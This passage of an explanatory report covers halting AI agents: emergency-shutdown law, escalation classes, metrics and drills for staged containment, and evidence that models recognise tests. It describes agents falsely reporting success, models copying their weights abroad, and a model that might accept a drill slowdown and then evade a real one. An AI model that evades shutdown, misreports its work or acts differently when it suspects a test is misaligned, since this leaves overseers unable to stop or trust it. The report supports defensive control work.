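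The withdrawal had consequences beyond Anthropic. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a tech industry source said foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought the US government could switch it off. An executive order earlier in June had set up a voluntary framework for new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the directive the preclearance regime that the order disclaimed, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary in name only. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government still hadn't published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covers.

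Few people in this dispute argue against giving the government this power. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and define a process.

### When stopping one company isn't enough

An order to a developer works only while the developer controls the system. Gruetzemacher plans for cases in which the developer may not have control, and sorts the responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

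| Class | If the system is working against people | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0: one data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolation, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, rate limits, human checkpoints |
| 1: substantial restrictions on infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying it computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
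| 2: widespread shutdown | Turning off power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

In the first column of measures, each step needs approval from a higher level than the last. Class 2 needs approval from the highest political authority and extremely high confidence that the threat is real. Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false alarm would be destructive. He makes an exception for triggers with extreme thresholds, in case the loss of control has already left people unable to act.

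An emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act would mostly fall into Class 0. A model copying its weights to rented computers abroad would meet the bill's definition of lost control, but the developer could shut down only its own service. Stopping the copies would require cloud companies, network operators and other governments to cooperate, and the bill gives the Secretary no emergency power over companies that only rent out computers.

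Gruetzemacher argues that governments can set up automatic breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, because stock exchanges and nuclear plants already have them. Escalation is harder to prepare, since someone has to decide in advance who may authorise each step. He also suggests that escalation may need a default action in case the people who control the infrastructure can't be reached. A company needs the same arrangement on a smaller scale, because an on-call manager may be asleep when a model has to stop.

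## Testing a staged response before relying on it

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify 1,213 AI incidents and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. For agents, the obstacle was usually a lack of technical capacity to stop them, more than a lack of legal authority. An operator who has built that capacity still has to test whether it works, and six measures cover most of the ways it can fail.

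| Measure | How to count it | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time to alarm | From the first wrong action to the alarm | Starting the clock when someone reads the alarm |
| Time to effect | From the alarm until outside services limit or refuse the agent's actions | Stopping the clock when the runtime reports success |
| Actions in between | Wrong actions that took effect before the stop | Counting only the ones the runtime logged |
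| False trips a day | Responses started on healthy agents in real traffic | Estimating the number from drills |
| Share of state recovered | Unfinished tasks that the restored agent or its replacement can continue correctly | Counting files instead of tasks |
| Time to safe restart | From suspension until an agent that meets the restart conditions is working | Stopping the clock when the process starts |

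Dehghantanha and Homayoun combine the first two measures into one, "Time-to-Contain". They recommend regular fire drills with safe incidents, such as a deliberate infinite loop, and reporting the slowest results as well as the median. Recording the two parts separately as well would show whether the alarm or the stop was late, and so whether to improve the sensor or the way of stopping.

They also warn against letting the system under test evaluate its own performance, so proof that an agent has stopped should come from the services that receive its actions.

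Even a working stop does not take effect immediately. In a test reported in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), software that checked for revoked authority every 5 seconds took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2, to start refusing every request.

If testers measured only whether a malicious agent stopped, a mechanism that stopped every agent, harmless or not, would score perfectly. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tests messages meant to halt malicious web agents, and therefore also tests each message on 250 harmless tasks.

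### AGENTSAFE's targets

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a paper by three IBM employees, proposes a staged response with explicit performance targets. As the severity of the problem increases, the response moves from limiting the rate of individual tool calls to pausing the agent, then isolating it from sensitive resources, and finally using a kill switch from which the agent can't recover.

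Each operator commits to a maximum time to halt, a probability that the halt works and conditions for recovery. In the paper's example, a medical agent that tries to open records without the patient's consent must stop within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time.

*AGENTSAFE* gives no evidence that any system meets this target. It plans to run 50 to 100 test scenarios and count how often containment succeeds in time, but it reports no results. That is also too few scenarios, since supporting a claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Running the same 100 scenarios 30 times would give much weaker evidence than running 3,000 different ones.

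Whether 200 milliseconds is realistic depends on how the system recognises a violation. A fixed rule that checks for consent before opening a record can easily be that fast, but a language model that has to judge what happened can't. AIR, the incident-response software that Xiao and colleagues tested, took about 7 to 12 seconds on average to recognise an incident, depending on the type of agent, and another 11 to 26 seconds to contain and repair it. An operator who uses both kinds of check needs a separate time target for each.

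If a test sets a single time limit for the whole response, testers can't tell from a missed limit whether detection or mitigation was late. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) gives the system separate time limits for detecting a deliberately injected fault and mitigating it.

### A drill with 200 payment agents

Suppose a company has 200 agents, each paying one supplier invoice a minute for $4,000 on average. The company runs a drill on copies of these agents, connected to its bank's test service, which keeps its own ledger but moves no money. The drill team writes false bank details for several suppliers into one agent's memory.

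Nobody tells the on-call staff that this is a drill, because it also tests whether they are willing to use the stop mechanism. Perez describes an accident near Boston in February 2026 in which a man was caught at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

| Time | Event | Altered payments so far |
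|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent sends its first payment to an altered account | 1 |
| 10:03:00 | The bank's ledger, which runs a minute behind, shows three payments to new accounts, and the first alarm goes off | 4 |
| 10:03:05 | The runtime slows the agent to one payment every five minutes | 4 |
| 10:08:05 | The agent sends another altered payment, and the drill team blocks the bank's reply | 5 |
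| 10:10 | An automatic check finds that the new accounts don't match the suppliers' contracts; the runtime suspends the agent and its two sub-agents | 5 |
| 10:12 | The runtime saves a checkpoint and an evidence copy | 5 |
| 10:25 | An engineer confirms the problem and halts the agent and its sub-agents | 5 |
| 10:40 | Reconciliation with the bank's ledger shows that the unanswered payment went through | 5 |
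| 12:33 | A replacement starts with clean memory and new credentials, and a person approves its first payments | 5 |

The alarm took three minutes, and the slowdown took effect five seconds later. Four of the five altered payments went out before the slowdown, so a faster sensor would help more than a faster stop. The replacement started work 2 hours and 23 minutes after the suspension and could continue 57 of the agent's 60 unfinished invoices. It could not continue the other three because their approvals were recorded only in the discarded memory.

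Blocking the reply tests whether reconciliation can determine if the payment went through. If the runtime had treated the payment as failed, it would have reported $16,000 in altered payments instead of $20,000, and nobody would have asked the bank to recover the other $4,000.

To compare this with other responses, suppose each hour an agent is stopped costs $40 in late fees and overtime. With no response, the fault continues until the accounts department checks the ledger at 18:00.

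| Response | Altered payments | Money exposed | Cost of lost work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None until 18:00 | 480 | $1,920,000 | $0 | $1,920,000 |
| Staged, as in the drill | 5 | $20,000 | About $100 | $20,100 |
| Whole fleet halted at the first alarm until 12:33 | 4 | $16,000 | $20,000 | $36,000 |
| Only the suspect agent suspended at the first alarm | 4 | $16,000 | $100 | $16,100 |

Halting the fleet prevents one altered payment of $4,000 but costs $19,900 because it also stops the 199 healthy agents. Suspending only the suspect agent prevents the same payment and leaves the others working.

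This company should suspend payment agents at the first alarm instead of slowing them first. If the alarm is false and the automatic check clears it after seven minutes, slowing the agent costs $3.73 in lost work and suspending it costs $4.67. Slowing therefore saves less than a dollar per false alarm but costs an extra $4,000 when the alarm is real, so it is worthwhile only if there are more than about 4,000 false alarms for every real one.

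Halting the fleet looks even worse when false trips are counted. If there are four a day and each is cleared after seven minutes, halting the fleet every time would cost about $3,700 a day, compared with $15 for slowing one agent each time.

The immediate halt is the better response if the fault can spread. Suppose the false details are in a supplier list that all the agents share, and one more agent picks them up after 10:03. Under the staged response, that agent also sends five altered payments before the runtime suspends it, and the total rises to $40,200. Halting the fleet still costs $36,000, because the second agent stops before it reads the list. Halting the fleet also costs less than suspending agents one at a time if two more agents would have picked up the details.

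If ten more agents would have done so, halting the fleet is cheaper than the staged response once the chance that the list is the source reaches 8%. Responders therefore need to find out quickly whether the bad data is shared.

### Pass and fail tests

A drill tests the whole response at once, so one stage can hide a fault in another. If suspension always works, for example, the drill never tests the cutoff. Each stage therefore needs its own test, and missing evidence that a stage works should count as a failure.

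| Stage | What the testers do | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Make the agent and its sub-agents send payments as fast as they can | The bank receives at most one every five minutes from all of them together, and a stop command still gets through |
| Suspend | Suspend the agent when it has several payments ready | The bank receives none of them before a reviewer decides |
| Checkpoint | Destroy the original machine and restore the copy on a clean one | The agent can continue its unfinished invoices and repeats no finished payment |
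| Cutoff | Disable the slow stage, crash the runtime and exceed the spending cap | The bank refuses further payments |
| Logs | Halt the agent abruptly while payments are going out | A log on another machine accounts for every payment in the bank's ledger |
| Restart | Try to restart with the false details still in memory, then without a recorded approval | The runtime refuses both times |

The suspension test needs several payments in the same step because some frameworks pause only the action that is waiting for approval, and a test with one payment at a time would miss this fault. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan found it in all five of the tested frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, one of the five, all 577 actions that shared a step with an approval request went ahead during the pause.

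Destroying the original machine matters because a brief interruption is much easier to survive. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) found that a resumable call was enough to recover from an interruption, but when the process lost its state, recovery depended on a copy stored elsewhere. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent may write a slightly different request that the server treats as new. Testers should therefore check that a repeated payment keeps its original identifier.

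In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how much these identifiers help agents recover from simulated faults, such as a request that took effect only after it had timed out. When every action could carry an identifier, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the runs that still had a duplicate, the agent had left the identifier out at first or changed it when it retried. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so their reports can't be used as test results.

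The log test should cover a failure of the log. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a runtime that doesn't mark an action as complete until it has saved the evidence. When log writes failed, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved. The full set of safeguards also cut the runtime's throughput to about a seventh. An operator has to decide in advance whether work should stop when logging fails, and for payments it probably should.

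Xu's results also show why counting duplicates isn't enough. With reconciliation switched off, the runtime duplicated no actions after a crash, but it couldn't determine for any of the 100 completed actions whether it had happened.

Before a restart, the runtime can check for the old fault by giving the new agent the invoices from the incident and seeing which accounts it tries to pay on the test service. Other agents that share its memory need the same test. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents kept following a policy that someone had revoked but not removed from their shared memory. A reviewing agent agreed with the first agent's decision 81.7% of the time, and 96.3% of the time when that decision was also in the memory. Filtering out revoked entries eliminated the problem in all 810 trials.

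Scripts can repeat most of these tests thousands of times, and should rerun them whenever the model, its tools or the runtime changes. Full drills with people are too expensive to repeat that often, so they give weaker evidence of reliability. After ten successful drills in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### What a drill can't show

A drill tests only faults somebody has thought of, and a bank's test service may be faster and more reliable than the real one. More realistic drills can reduce both problems. It is much harder to find out how a model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

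Current models are good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest model would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the strongest 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The benchmark measures what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted.

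There is some evidence that models recognize tests without being prompted to. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites signs of this inside a model on about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. But awareness of a test didn't systematically affect outcomes, and in one episode a model guessed that refusing might be the "correct" answer and went ahead anyway.

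Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence than such comparisons. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say it was being tested, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on what they do. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

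Some models probably do behave differently in some situations when they recognise a test, but nobody can yet say how large the effect would be in a particular drill. A model that recognises the drill might accept being slowed and then try to get round a real slowdown. Repeating the drill doesn't help if the model recognises it every time. A model may also notice a test without ever mentioning it.

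Testers can avoid part of the problem by replacing the model with a script that does the worst its permissions allow. As soon as the runtime slows it, the script sends the largest payments first, starts sub-agents, and tries to use old credentials and edit the log. If the cutoff holds, the result doesn't depend on what any model believes. But the script tries only what the testers thought of, and a capable model may find something else.

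The company can also slow a few healthy agents at random during real work. At the drill's rates, slowing two of the 200 for ten minutes a day would cost about $11. This shows how agents respond to a slowdown when they have no reason to suspect a drill. Because healthy agents are slowed too, a slowdown also gives an agent little evidence that anyone has noticed misbehaviour. The test still doesn't show what an agent with something to hide would do.
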